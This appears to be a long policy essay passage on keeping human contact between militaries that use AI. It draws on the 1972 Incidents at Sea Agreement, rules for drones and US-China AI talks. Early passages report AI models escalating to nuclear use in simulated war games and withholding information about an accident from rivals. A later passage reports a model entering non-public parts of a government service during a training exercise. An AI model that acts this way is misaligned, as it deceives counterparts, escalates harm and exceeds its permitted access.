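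People escalate in war games too, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players to compare with. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but history is a poor control because no leader has faced his scenarios. The Lamparth study is the best direct comparison, but it supports only the conclusion that the models it tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, could be more aggressive than experts in the crisis it simulated. Repeating Payne's games with experienced officers would be more useful than running more games between models.

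### Messages that a rival could check

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing to build very capable AI, but they suggest that it might help states monitor arms-control agreements, misread each other less often and make binding promises. They weigh these possible benefits against the shorter decision times that an AI race would probably bring.

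Binding promises would solve the gunslingers' problem, and in theory software could make them. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that can read each other's code could keep the peace where people can't. Suppose each gunslinger hands his gun to a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, hold fire; otherwise shoot". Two copies will both hold fire. A gunslinger who secretly substitutes a more aggressive program will get shot at, so he gains nothing by cheating.

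This works only if each program can see the code the other is actually running. A government could show its rival one program and use another. It would also be reluctant to show the real code, since an enemy who can read it can work out how to fool the system. And modern AI models don't follow a few readable rules, so even with the real code, the other side might not be able to predict what the system will do.

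There is little evidence that AI systems would exchange better messages than people do. The "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" proposal was clearer than most diplomatic promises, but nothing stopped the agent that made it from attacking without warning. In Payne's games, the models had private information about an accident that could have calmed their rivals, but they did not share it.

Software could still make true messages easier to check. Two systems could exchange the position of every drone near a border each second, far more than two officers could read out over a phone. Each system could then compare the other's list with its own radar. A digital signature can prove which government sent a list, but not that the positions are right, so each side's radar would matter as much as the Soviet ships did to Kosygin in 1967.

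## Why did the Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and can it cover uncrewed forces?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they met on or over the high seas. Nearly all of those ships and aircraft had crews. Other governments have copied the agreement, and people who want similar rules for drones usually start from it. Whether a version for drones would work depends on why the original did.

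### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate far from home, and its ships began following American aircraft carriers. The Americans put destroyers in their way, a practice sailors call shouldering. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) lists other habits of the period, such as aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side's ships, flying low over them and shining searchlights onto their bridges.

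On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* was trying to keep a Soviet destroyer away from the carrier *Hornet*. Over about two hours an observer counted 14 approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within 50 feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). The ships then scraped along each other for about a minute. The next day *Walker* collided with a second Soviet destroyer, leaving a small hole above the waterline in each ship. Nobody seems to have been hurt.

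The two ships then argued about the law by signal lamp. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship accused *Walker* of breaking the international rules of navigation. *Walker*'s captain, Commander Stephan McClaren, thought the Soviet crew must have written the message beforehand. Twenty minutes later, *Walker* replied that the Soviet ship had broken Rule 21 by not keeping its course and speed.

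*The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) retells a different account by Anatoly Sobolev, the Soviet captain in the first collision. He recalled that intelligence officers had come aboard to photograph a new type of American escort ship from within 200 or 300 metres, and that *Walker* ran into his ship at about 28 knots. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, said that *Walker*'s crew had already lowered fenders over the side, as if they expected a bump. Streifer and Sabitov also argue that American records have named the wrong Soviet ship ever since.

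Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested giving captains guidance on protecting their ships, including by using their weapons. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones later distinguished three dangers in encounters between American and Soviet ships: a collision, a political crisis over it, and a captain mistaking harassment for an attack and opening fire. Ordinary navigation rules deal only with collisions.

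The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later, a Soviet bomber made several low passes over the American carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the sea, killing everyone on the plane. The Soviet government still did not accept the offer. Then, on 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the eastern Mediterranean. The collision knocked seven Soviet sailors into the water, and two died. The Soviet government agreed to talks the next day, though its officials may have been working on that answer since before the collision.

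Naval officers did much of the negotiating, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow gave them a deadline. The naval historian David Winkler, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, quotes an American negotiator as saying he knew they had a deal once he heard about the trip, because leaders want something to sign at summits. Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

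### The rules and the complaints procedure

The rules are short, as set out by the Federation of American Scientists and by Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not disrupt the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling.
- A ship that is following another to watch it keeps far enough away not to endanger or "embarrass" it, which in naval language means to hamper its movements.
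- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or lights up its bridge.
- Pilots use the greatest caution near the other side's ships and aircraft, and do no aerobatics over ships.
- Ships use agreed international signals when they manoeuvre within sight of each other.
- Each government normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

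The agreement does not specify a distance for "well clear." The two governments agreed to consider fixed distances later but never added any, so officers had to judge for themselves how close was too close. In the first year the navies also created coded signals that a captain could use to tell the other side what he was about to do.

If one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it reported this through naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, without involving diplomats. Delegations from the two navies met once a year in Moscow or Washington to review the complaints. At their first meeting, in May 1973, they extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

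The agreement does not limit how many ships either side may build or what weapons they carry. Chai reports that by 2003 Russia had 11 similar agreements with other countries. Some later texts of this kind add rules on newer equipment. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes one such rule, a ban on using lasers in ways that could injure a crew or "cause damage to the equipment on board".

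### How much did incidents fall?

The usual claim is that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40. Chai takes the second figure from John Lehman, a later navy secretary, who gave it for the year to June 1983. Pedrozo dates the same fall to within two years of the agreement. Authors have probably repeated a single figure from one another and left out its date.

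Lehman's version has a named source and a definite period, but he was a senior official praising his own navy's agreement, and his 40 "potentially dangerous" incidents may not be comparable to the earlier 100 "serious" ones. According to Charles Bogart's review, Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists over 300 reportable incidents involving the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. That would be about seven a year, so it can't be a count of the same thing as Lehman's 40.

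Still, incidents probably did fall. Soviet warships spent more time in distant waters in the early 1980s than in the late 1960s, so they had more chances to collide with American ships. Lehman's figure also fits what American officers remembered. But the agreement has no rules for encounters between submerged submarines and ships, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

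The agreement's first hard test came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between the two navies and gives the agreement part of the credit. But Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the US Navy at the time, wrote that Soviet ships spent days at the end of October rehearsing attacks on the American carriers, which seems inconsistent with the agreement's ban on simulated attacks.

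In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, a ship they had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, talked the department out of it by arguing that Moscow might treat a delay as a breach of the agreement and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. Two weeks later, the Americans presented their complaints in Moscow.

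After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the next review. The only serious delay of the decade came in 1985, when Washington postponed the review from May to November because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany.

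### Rules, interest or acquaintance?

In 1985, Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control. He noted that Soviet officers seemed pleased to discuss incidents between "brothers at sea", and that the US Navy did little to draw public attention to the agreement. Winkler attributes its success to mutual interest, simple rules, professional negotiators, careful preparation, hospitality, discretion, and each side's ability to check who was at fault. Chai lists mostly the same factors but omits hospitality, the one closest to a personal tie.

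Navigation rules alone did not prevent the *Walker* collisions in 1967, when both ships quoted them to each other by signal lamp. The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered hostile conduct that those rules did not, such as aiming guns. It also provided a way to complain privately.

Shared interest explains more of the agreement's success. Chai points out that navies have few ships and that each one is expensive. The Soviets took up the American offer the day after a collision killed two of their sailors. They also feared that a young and inexperienced officer might start a superpower showdown, according to a review of Winkler's book in the Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs (2019).

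But both navies also had reason to avoid collisions in 1967. Zumwalt blamed incidents partly on "peppery ship captains", and an admiral who told his captains to back off then would have seemed to be giving way. After the 1972 agreement, he could tell them to follow rules that bound both sides equally. Lehman said that when the Americans saw a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next yearly meeting, "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters came up alongside Soviet bombers because Soviet officers had complained.

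The Soviet navy also had a selfish reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the navy valued having its own dealings with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services.

The best evidence that personal acquaintance helped the agreement work is an anecdote. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American side at the first review, ordered his delegation to be completely honest with the Russians. When the Russian admiral, Vladimir Alekseyev, arrived in Washington, the airline had lost his bags, and he demanded to know where they were. Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching them. Alekseyev spent the rest of his visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. When Weinel flew to Moscow a year later, his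 hosts checked their watches as they delivered his bags, which took about four minutes.

Winkler credits this rapport with helping the first review go well, and it may have. After the invasion of Afghanistan, however, the Americans refused most of the dinners and outings, a pared-down style Winkler calls "saltines and seltzer". This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded. The talks still stayed cordial, and Lehman said the agreement was working very well, though most of the captains who had to obey the rules had never been to one of the dinners.

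So acquaintance probably came a distant third, behind shared interest and the complaints procedure. But according to the Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs, Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American and used almost no Russian sources. This weakens the ranking, because the Soviet motives described here are mostly American guesses.

Politics also affects how well the rules are followed. Lawfare called the aggressive Russian flying of the 2010s a historic anomaly and said incidents had increased only as relations worsened. In June 2016, a Russian frigate came within 150 yards of an American carrier that was launching aircraft. The two navies still kept meeting, and held their yearly talks in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

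### The Black Sea in February 1988

On 12 February 1988 two American warships, *Yorktown* and *Caron*, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They were asserting the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. Soviet ships rammed both of them.

The agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not help the captains. Each side's captains were doing what their government wanted, not acting out of temper.

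At the review that summer a Soviet admiral protested that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". The head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed, and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments settled the matter in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively. The yearly meeting helped by giving an American admiral a private place to admit that his opponent had a point. Rules could not have produced this bargain, because the two sides disagreed about which rules applied.

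### Why the Chinese agreements achieved less

The United States and China have agreed to most of the rules in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. In 1998 their defence ministries set up yearly consultations on safety at sea. In 2014 the navies of 21 Pacific countries endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which gives ships a common set of signals. That November the two defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships, and a section on aircraft followed in 2015. Winkler concludes that the mechanisms of the 1972 agreement are already in place.

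The new rules seemed to help at first. In October 2015 MarineLink reported that American officers credited them with preventing any repeat of two bad encounters in 2013 and 2014. But American and Chinese warships later came within 40 metres of each other, and aircraft within 6 metres, according to *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023). By October 2023 the Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

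Winkler's main explanation is that the two sides want different things. The Americans want their crews to be safe in waters they consider international, while China also wants foreign forces out of those waters. Soviet admirals were willing and able to restrain their captains. But Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over US forces in the Pacific, said he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he is right, a complaint to Beijing about a reckless pilot would go to the people who told him to be more aggressive.

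The rules do not cover many of the Chinese vessels involved. When Chinese ships blocked the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, two cargo ships made the most dangerous manoeuvres, with a navy ship and two government patrol vessels present. Pedrozo writes that civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009. Anthony and colleagues write that coastguards, some heavily armed, have not been part of the talks on naval risk.

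Publicity makes admissions harder. During the Cold War the US Navy had a rubber stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it meant to discuss at the reviews. At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. Governments now often release video of an incident within days, and Winkler doubts that any Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying after that.

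The 1972 agreement was between the American and Soviet governments, while the US agreements with China are between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. Winkler would like the American and Chinese presidents to sign a new agreement at a summit.

Pedrozo opposed such an agreement with China in 2012, partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's standing and might win it a bigger share of the defence budget. But that kind of prestige seems to have made the Soviet navy so loyal to its agreement. He also argued that China's navy was too small and too close to home to count as an equal. That objection is weaker now that China's navy has more warships than the American one and sails much further. A navy with ships in distant oceans has more to lose from collisions there, and China may come to want what the Soviet Union wanted in 1972.

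### A collision with no one aboard

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. By the American account, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea.

Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the pilots' conduct toward the MQ-9 would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew. The 1972 text defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft, so the pilots' duty to take care near the other side's aircraft did not extend to the MQ-9.

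A better definition might not have stopped the Russian pilots in 2023. In April 2016 a Russian fighter did a barrel roll over a crewed American reconnaissance plane, even though the agreement certainly covers such planes. The difference from the 1980s is in what happens afterwards. Back then, the Americans would have sent a complaint through the attaché and perhaps heard at the next review that the pilot was in trouble. In 2023 the Pentagon released the video, Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone, and its defence minister gave the pilots awards. The two countries' defence ministers did at least speak by phone the day after the crash.

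### Proposals for machines

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement and the 2014 code. It would aim to reduce accidental escalation by autonomous ships and aircraft, and to make it clearer how far humans intended what these machines do. They also suggested marking autonomous systems so that other forces can recognise them, and keeping the systems out of certain areas.

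Shugart, a former American submarine officer, found that the 2014 US-Chinese rules and the 2014 code both appear to exclude uncrewed warships, and he lists what would have to change.

| Existing rule | Problem with an uncrewed craft | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Don't shine lights at a bridge or lasers at people | There are no people to dazzle | Don't blind its sensors or jam its control link |
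| Talk over the usual radio frequencies | It may not be equipped to use them | Standard signals for uncrewed craft |
| Show the lights, shapes and sounds set by the collision regulations | The regulations assume a master and crew | New lights, shapes and sounds, and a definition of the remote operator's responsibility |
| Don't board or salvage the other side's military vessels without consent | It may not count as one | Extend the rule to uncrewed craft |
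| None | Its owner may have lost control of it | A signal that says so |

The salvage rule matters in practice. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the drone's mother ship was trying to recover it. China returned it five days later.

Some existing texts go further than the 2014 rules. A US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations, 1990) covers interference with command and control networks when it could harm people or damage equipment. Jamming a drone's control link until it crashes seems to fit that description, though the agreement was not written with drones in mind. Later bans on damaging equipment with lasers could also protect a drone's camera.

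Shugart offers Washington three options. It could declare, alone or with allies, that it will treat uncrewed craft as covered by the existing rules. It could negotiate small amendments with China. Or it could seek new agreements, including ones to ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft and to set areas where such craft would be unarmed.

The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution tested these ideas in a wargame set in the South China Sea in about 2030, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The players concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart reasons that Washington would give up little, since it would probably program its drones to behave that way anyway. He also concedes that such measures may do little in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might deliberately use drones to harass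 each other at low risk.

Talks in 2025 and 2026 mostly addressed the problem indirectly. American and Chinese officers met under the 1998 agreement in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November to review encounters at sea and in the air. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body behind the collision regulations, was due to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous merchant ships in May 2026, but such a code does not govern warships. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed principles for its use, but the United States and China did not.

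### What a programmer could write down

Software could follow some of the 1972 rules better than people do. A program does not get bored or angry on the tenth close pass. An engineer can program it not to point a fire-control radar at a ship in peacetime, and it will never do so to show off. Notices of dangerous exercises could go straight into its route planning.

A captain can interpret "well clear", but software needs a specific distance, and the US and Soviet navies never agreed on one. Chai suggested fixed distances for sensitive waters around Taiwan, partly because he did not think the two navies there had enough experience to rely on judgement. Software would need fixed distances for a similar reason.

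A published number can also be exploited. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat always turns away to stay 500 metres from other ships. A rival can send a trawler at it again and again. If each approach shifts the boat 200 metres sideways, ten approaches an hour over an eight-hour night will move it 16 kilometres from what it was supposed to watch. On 9 May 1967, the day before the first *Walker* collision, the destroyer *Taylor* faced this kind of pressure, and the Soviet ship backed off only when *Taylor* refused to yield. A programmer could tell the boat to stop yielding after the third approach, but if the other navy has programmed its boats the same way, they will collide.

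Shugart's argument that unilateral rules would have almost no downside therefore seems too optimistic for craft that have to hold a position, though it is more convincing for craft that are only passing through.

Coded signals should be easy to program, since both sides already have the code book, but it is harder to verify who sent them. In June 2021 somebody, reportedly Russia, broadcast false positions showing a British and a Dutch warship sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both were in port elsewhere. Anthony and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a false collision warning makes a ship change course and perhaps hit something. A lookout might notice that there is no ship where the screen shows one. An uncrewed boat would need to check with its cameras and radar, and would also need signals that carry cryptographic proof of origin.

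The signal for lost control has a precedent. A merchant ship that can't manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, or two black balls by day, and other ships keep out of its way. A drone could do something similar when its control link fails, but if its software is faulty, it may not detect that anything is wrong. Its owner may also prefer not to signal, since doing so could tell a rival that the drone is easy to capture. The models in Payne's simulated crises never admitted an accident to their opponents. A government that caused a collision deliberately, however, would have reason to use the signal as evidence that it was an accident.

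### The yearly meeting without captains

Drones could give the yearly review better evidence. Officers used to argue from photographs, charts and logbooks, while a drone may record everything its sensors detect. But a full recording would show a rival how good those sensors are, so each navy would probably hand over only selected clips, and the other would suspect it of leaving out anything that made it look bad.

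When a Soviet admiral said that his pilot would be punished, the Americans learned that Moscow had not wanted the pilot to fly that way. When software flies a drone too close, there is nobody to punish. An admiral could promise to correct the software, and the correction might reach every drone in the fleet within a day, much faster than discipline spreads among captains. But the other side couldn't see the correction, and the next update might undo it, so the other side would have to judge by how the drones behaved over the following months.

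Such a meeting also has less to do if the software behaves as designed. The 1972 agreement worked largely because admirals on both sides wanted some of their captains to act more safely, and each complaint gave them a reason to insist on it. An autonomous drone does more or less what its navy built it to do. If it crowds a rival's ship by design, someone at headquarters approved that behaviour, and the talks become a dispute about policy, like the American complaints to Beijing. The old method should work best for faults, when a drone does something neither navy wanted.

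Some of what the officers learned from each other had nothing to do with collisions. Melanson worked out why the Soviet navy cared so much about the agreement, and Mustin found that he agreed with a Soviet complaint about his own government's policy. Two engineers comparing sensor logs might come to understand each other's software without learning about such matters. If navies want that kind of understanding to continue, they will have to keep sending people to the talks who command ships, or who at least decide what the drones are for.

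## Can human contact be kept or rebuilt between commands that use AI?

Navies can keep sending officers to yearly talks as long as both sides want to, but contact in a crisis has to happen at short notice, often between people who are angry with each other. Since 2024 the American and Chinese presidents have made several promises about AI and crisis communication. They have agreed that people should stay involved in the most serious decisions, but they have not agreed on whom those people could call.

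### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Officials from the two countries had held one round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, after which Lawfare published an early call for a hotline for AI incidents.

The nuclear statement is narrow, since a president who gives the launch order himself complies with it even if software produced the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of targets. The Pentagon had already promised more in its 2022 nuclear posture review, which says it will keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision.

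The next promises came in September 2026. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed there that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and on the 26th the two governments announced what they had agreed:

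- They would hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency.
- The two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to a second bulletin from Xinhua.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and had little detail. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the reporter that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an effort to make stability more durable than the two leaders' personal diplomacy could.

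The governments also used different words for what they had agreed to discuss. Beijing called it AI, while the White House called it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. A fault in a drone's navigation software is plainly an AI incident, but it would be odd to call it a superintelligence incident, so American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether to report it.

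Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He rephrased this twice in the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying that the technology must not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should start "without a human being involved".

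The first of these promises would cover a radar operator's choice of which drone to track, while the other two would cover only large operations. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

### What is still unsettled

Neither government appears to have announced signing the military memorandum by early December. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks, although both sides hoped to finish before Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be an obvious occasion to sign.

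The November round of the AI dialogue is just as hard to confirm. Around the start of that month's second week, Bessent spoke of the dialogue as already established and the incident channel as still being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced since then that the talks took place, though officials may have met quietly.

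The two governments have also not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger a warning or how the side receiving one should respond. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

In a case from June 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal training exercise. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States. OpenAI's staff would have known it was an accident before anyone in Washington did. The channel to Beijing would help only if the company told the government quickly and the official on duty had permission to pass the information on.

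In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also promised notice if their warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A list of AI incidents that require notice could be about as short. It might start with software that has entered the other side's networks, an armed machine that has stopped obeying its operators, and a false warning that has led one side to raise its alert.

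### Promises that nobody can check

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are best seen as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other. They don't limit what either country builds, and she points out that they include no means of enforcement or verification.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no inspectors, but an American captain could see when a Soviet ship came too close. An American officer cannot see whether a Chinese commander thought about a strike for an hour or clicked "approve" on a list. Each government could keep records of who approved what, but would be unlikely to show them to its rival, since they would reveal how its forces choose targets. By Fearon's standard, a promise that commanders will consider each strike is therefore cheap talk, because a government could make it without intending to keep it.

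The promise may still be useful at home, even if neither government trusts the other. A Pentagon official who wants to slow down an automation project can now point out that the president promised Xi a human would be involved, and a Chinese officer might do the same if his superiors let him.

Some Americans want the talks to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for the two governments defining red lines, for instance on autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* concludes that neither is achievable in the next phase.

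R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns Washington against letting talks drift into enforceable limits, as talks did with the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. But it supports crisis channels, which would not hold back American developers. Hardly anyone in the debate objects to these channels, and the disagreement is about arms control.

Mistrust could stop even that. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite rivalry and accusations of AI theft. But a report on a cyber incident reveals something about how the sender's systems fail, which a thief could use.

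### A habit of talking

In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that a communication channel will not work in an emergency unless people are already used to using it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose building a habit of contact through a standing dialogue on AI incidents, modelled on the yearly US-Chinese consultations on safety at sea that began in 1998. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides get something practical or strategic out of them.

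Their model has survived for almost three decades, but it was among the meetings that Beijing refused in 2020 and cancelled in 2022. Officers who talk regularly also do not always talk when they need to. Indian and Pakistani officers have for years spoken on their military hotline every week, normally on Tuesdays, but nobody used it when India's stray missile flew into Pakistan on a Wednesday.

Washington and Moscow also had a routine. Their operators tested the 1963 hotline around the clock, with the Americans sending passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain and the Russians sending Chekhov. The tests kept the machines working and the translators alert, but they didn't give either government practice at the hard part, agreeing on an answer.

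A better drill would rehearse getting a reply approved. Once a quarter, each side could receive an invented report, such as a drone out of control near a carrier, and seek approval from whoever would approve a real reply. The staffs would learn how long approval takes. If Beijing needed nine hours in a drill, American commanders would at least know not to read anything into the first eight hours of silence in a crisis.

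### A person in the loop with nobody to call

Engineers usually say that a person is "in the loop" if a machine cannot act until the person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Bessent's word, "involved", could mean either, or even that someone wrote the machine's instructions in advance.

In an invented case, software recommends at three in the morning that an air-defence captain jam a group of approaching drones. She has 90 seconds to approve or refuse, so there is a human in the loop even in the strictest sense.

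She thinks the drones may be lost and would like to ask. But she doesn't know who commands them, or whether anybody does, and her post has no line to the other side. A call through interpreters takes about ten minutes. Her orders don't allow her to speak to foreign forces, and an officer who picked up on the other side would also need permission to answer. Her government would have to give her a counterpart, enough time and the authority to speak before she could make the call.

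Jamming a few drones is also not a "major" military action. In the hypothetical clash that began with a gust of wind, a government could argue that the first shots, fired only at machines, fell below that level too. People could therefore be killed before either president broke the promise in Bessent's narrower wording.

A captain who can refuse is still worth having. The captain might wait, as Perroots did, and human contact is impossible without someone to make it.

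### Ways to put contact back

People have suggested several ways to give someone like the captain a call to make, or to make the call unnecessary. Armed forces have tried parts of each.

| Design | What governments or researchers have tried | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Required pause and call | Pauses to check a warning inside one military | A call to the rival as a required step |
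| Named counterparts and exchanges | Yearly US-Soviet and US-Chinese talks on safety at sea | Pairs of officers responsible for AI systems |
| Resilient links | Back-up circuits for the Washington-Moscow hotline | CATALINK, as a line between rivals |
| Machine-readable notices | Notices of missile tests in a standard format | Live exchange of positions or intentions |
| AI translation and mediation | Everyday translation; experiments with volunteers | Either one on a crisis line |

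#### A required pause and call

A command could list actions that its forces may not take based on a software assessment until someone has called the other side or a fixed time has passed. The list might include boarding a rival's ship in peacetime or jamming a warning satellite. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* says that states would first have to agree on which triggers and which responses matter most. It adds that a military response may itself use AI-enabled weapons, which could also fail. The list should therefore cover replies to an incident as well as first moves.

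Human contact within one side's command has helped expose a false alarm. On 9 November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers conferred, checked the satellites and radars directly, and found nothing. This took about six minutes, during which fighters took off and the president's emergency command plane left without him. Nobody called Moscow, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the incident afterwards and wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger.

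Adding a call takes a few more minutes and shows the rival what one has noticed. Staff could also come to treat the call as a formality, much as they might approve whatever the screen recommends. The rule also has to work when nobody answers, which is likely if the call is to Beijing. If the pause ends after a fixed time whether or not anyone answers, the rival can't prolong it by stalling, but an unanswered call may leave the officer more alarmed than before.

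#### Named counterparts

Each command could give the other the name of the officer responsible for its AI-enabled systems in a region, and the two officers could meet twice a year. They would tell each other, for example, which of their systems may act without approval and what a malfunction tends to look like from the outside.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to contact between officers than the time it takes. A 1999 US law restricts contacts that might give Chinese officers "inappropriate" insight into areas such as nuclear operations and reconnaissance, and a frank talk about targeting software would come close to breaking that law.

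The pairs would also not last long. If officers on both sides serve for three years but start on unrelated dates, any two will overlap for 18 months on average, enough for about three meetings. If both sides changed officers in the same month, each pair would have three years. No schedule can keep a pair together when a government puts one of the two officers under investigation. A line also should not depend on one person. The Russian officer in Syria waited 27 minutes because his usual contact was unavailable. Two or three officers on each side with overlapping terms would be safer, though they would know their counterparts less well.

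#### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology has worked for several years on CATALINK, a communications system that several countries could share and that is meant to work when ordinary networks are down. Leaders would send messages from a simple secure device through many relays using different radio frequencies, so the link would survive the loss of some relays. The hardware and software would be open to inspection, because no government would trust a closed system from a rival's supplier.

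The device uses ordinary parts, and the institute expects its cost to be low. Persuading governments to install it would be harder, because their own intelligence services would prefer to avoid it. No two rival governments are known to use it.

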